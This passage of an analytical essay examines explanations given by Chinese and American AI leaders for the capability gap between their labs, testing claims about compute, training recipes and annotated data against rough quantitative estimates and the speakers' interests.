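Liang gave investors a different explanation for the gap in 2026. According to meeting minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their compute.

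Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. That suggests he made remarks like those in the minutes, but it doesn't confirm each number.

Based on figures from Ho and colleagues, a twentyfold difference in compute would explain a lag of about 11 months. The best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year, and at the average slope, 20 times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 20, or about 0.50 units. The table shows how much would be left for the recipe to explain at different lags, assuming that the ratio of 20 applies to training compute.

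| DeepSeek's lag | Gap in effective compute | American recipe's efficiency relative to DeepSeek's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.3× | 0.1× |
| 6 months | 5.1× | 0.3× |
| 12 months | 26× | 1.3× |
| 18 months | 136× | 6.8× |

If DeepSeek is 12 months behind, Liang is nearly right that compute explains the whole gap. If it is 18 months behind, compute explains about 60% of the gap on a log scale, and American labs also have much better recipes. But DeepSeek's technical report on V4-Pro, published the same year, put that model only three to six months behind on reasoning. If that were the overall lag, DeepSeek's recipe would be about 4 to 9 times as efficient as its rivals'. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also emphasizes efficiency. DeepSeek's two figures for its own lag therefore imply opposite conclusions about its methods.

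Liang also said that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, roughly ten times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute. He can't know the American figure unless someone told him. The claim about money is also doubtful. At 60 tokens per parameter, training such a model would take 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization, the final run would cost about $370 million, or 5% of the $7.4 billion DeepSeek had raised. Research, failed runs and buying the chips would add a great deal to this. But the final run would occupy 20,000 H100s for more than a year, so a shortage of chips looks like a more immediate obstacle than money.

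In the question session, Liang attributed the gap in post-training mainly to high-quality annotated data, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), which was translated from an unconfirmed recording. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier, while Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. He also said that neither money nor chips limited how fast DeepSeek could expand this work, and he expected Chinese labs to have largely solved the problem within a year.

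A few minutes earlier he had said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much annotation as American labs, because expert work costs the same in China. He added that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data. The two answers are inconsistent about money, but both contradict his claim that every difference is due to computing power.

### Tang, Lin and Yao in Beijing

Researchers from several other Chinese labs discussed the gap with the United States at a Beijing summit on January 10, 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates part of the discussion, including a remark by Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, that the gap might still be widening. The remark spread widely, and Epoch AI quotes it to support the view that compute could widen the gap between the two countries' models.

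Tang said that because American models are mostly closed, Chinese success in open models had made people overestimate how far the gap had narrowed. This explanation doesn't involve compute, and he offered no measurement to support it. If he meant models that American labs haven't released, outsiders can't check the claim. Anthropic published scores for three unreleased models in December, which at least confirms that such models exist.

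Public models give mixed evidence. In April, Epoch AI weakly guessed that neither the compute gap nor the capability gap had changed much. By November, Ahmed reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Wang (2026) noted in *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains* that Tang spoke soon after Zhipu's stock-market debut. A founder whose company has just gone public has reason to play down a widening gap, so Tang's remark is more likely to be sincere.

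Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, blamed the gap on compute. He said that American labs might have 10 to 100 times as much, and that they used a huge amount of it for research on the next generation of models. Qwen used most of its compute to meet existing commitments.

The first part fits Epoch AI's figures for 2025, in which Anthropic spent 11 to 22 times as much on research compute as Z.ai (Zhipu) or MiniMax. The second part doesn't fit those two companies, since Z.ai devoted 95% of its compute spending to research and development and MiniMax 79%, compared with 60% at Anthropic. Lin may still be right about Alibaba, which has a large cloud business to supply.

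Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, wanted China to overcome its shortage of chipmaking equipment but put more weight on attitudes to risk. He argued that Chinese teams can reproduce almost anything within months once someone has proved that it works, but that too few of them try ideas that might fail. This would produce a steady lag of a few months, similar to the one Raschka measured for open-weight models. Such a lag is hard to express as a compute multiplier, because a follower's recipe could be as efficient as the leader's once the follower catches up.

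At the same summit, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, credited the Muon optimizer with doubling how much Kimi learned from each token. Independent tests found a factor of about 1.4 at best, but they used far smaller models, so Yang could have evidence that outsiders lack. However, a lab that uses its achievements to attract researchers and customers has little reason to tune the older optimizer as carefully as Muon.

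The main obstacle may also change over time, so statements from different years could disagree without either being wrong. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, the CEO recalls that people first saw algorithms as the bottleneck, then worried about running out of data, and later worried about compute.

### One missing skill, or a whole model

DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 makes a narrower claim than Liang's. It attributes the model's weaker world knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to fewer training FLOP. This is plausible, because knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, and V3.2's base model was trained with much less compute than the leading labs could afford. But the report doesn't quantify the effect, and differences in the text each lab collected could produce the same weakness.

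Google was even vaguer about Gemini 3, which it released in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining and better post-training. Those two stages cover nearly all of a model's training, and either can improve through more compute, better algorithms or better data. Google had reason to advertise the result without telling OpenAI which of these had produced it.

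### What the speakers wanted

The table sets the causes that insiders named beside what each stood to gain. It includes Sam McCandlish's remark about Anthropic's efficiency.

| Speaker | Main cause named | Size given | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, July 2024 | Algorithms and data | 2× each | Recruiting researchers |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Usual progress in methods | About 4× a year | Keeping export controls |
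| Lin, January 2026 | Compute | 10× to 100× | Getting more chips for research |
| Yao, January 2026 | Unwillingness to take risks | None | Recruiting researchers |
| Liang, 2026 investor meeting | Compute | 20× | Raising money for chips |
| McCandlish, December 2026 | Efficient training | None | Impressing investors before a stock-market listing |

The explanations mostly serve the interests of the people giving them. Liang blamed methods and data when he was recruiting people to improve them, and compute when he was asking for money to buy it. Fan and Li report that DeepSeek wanted more money partly to expand its computing capacity and was preparing to go public. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says that Liang seems to have accepted the role of national champion. A national champion can conveniently blame a foreign chip ban for its shortfall.

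But DeepSeek had also improved its recipe since 2024, and American companies had greatly increased their spending on compute. Those changes alone might have led an honest founder to change his explanation.

Amodei and Liang have opposite interests in export controls, yet both say that a lack of chips holds Chinese labs back. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because both benefit from the claim. It implies that the controls work, which suits Amodei, and that Liang's engineers aren't to blame.

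Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more trust. Liang's answer about annotated data is one of them, if the recording is genuine, because he was telling investors that more of their money wouldn't close that part of the gap any faster.
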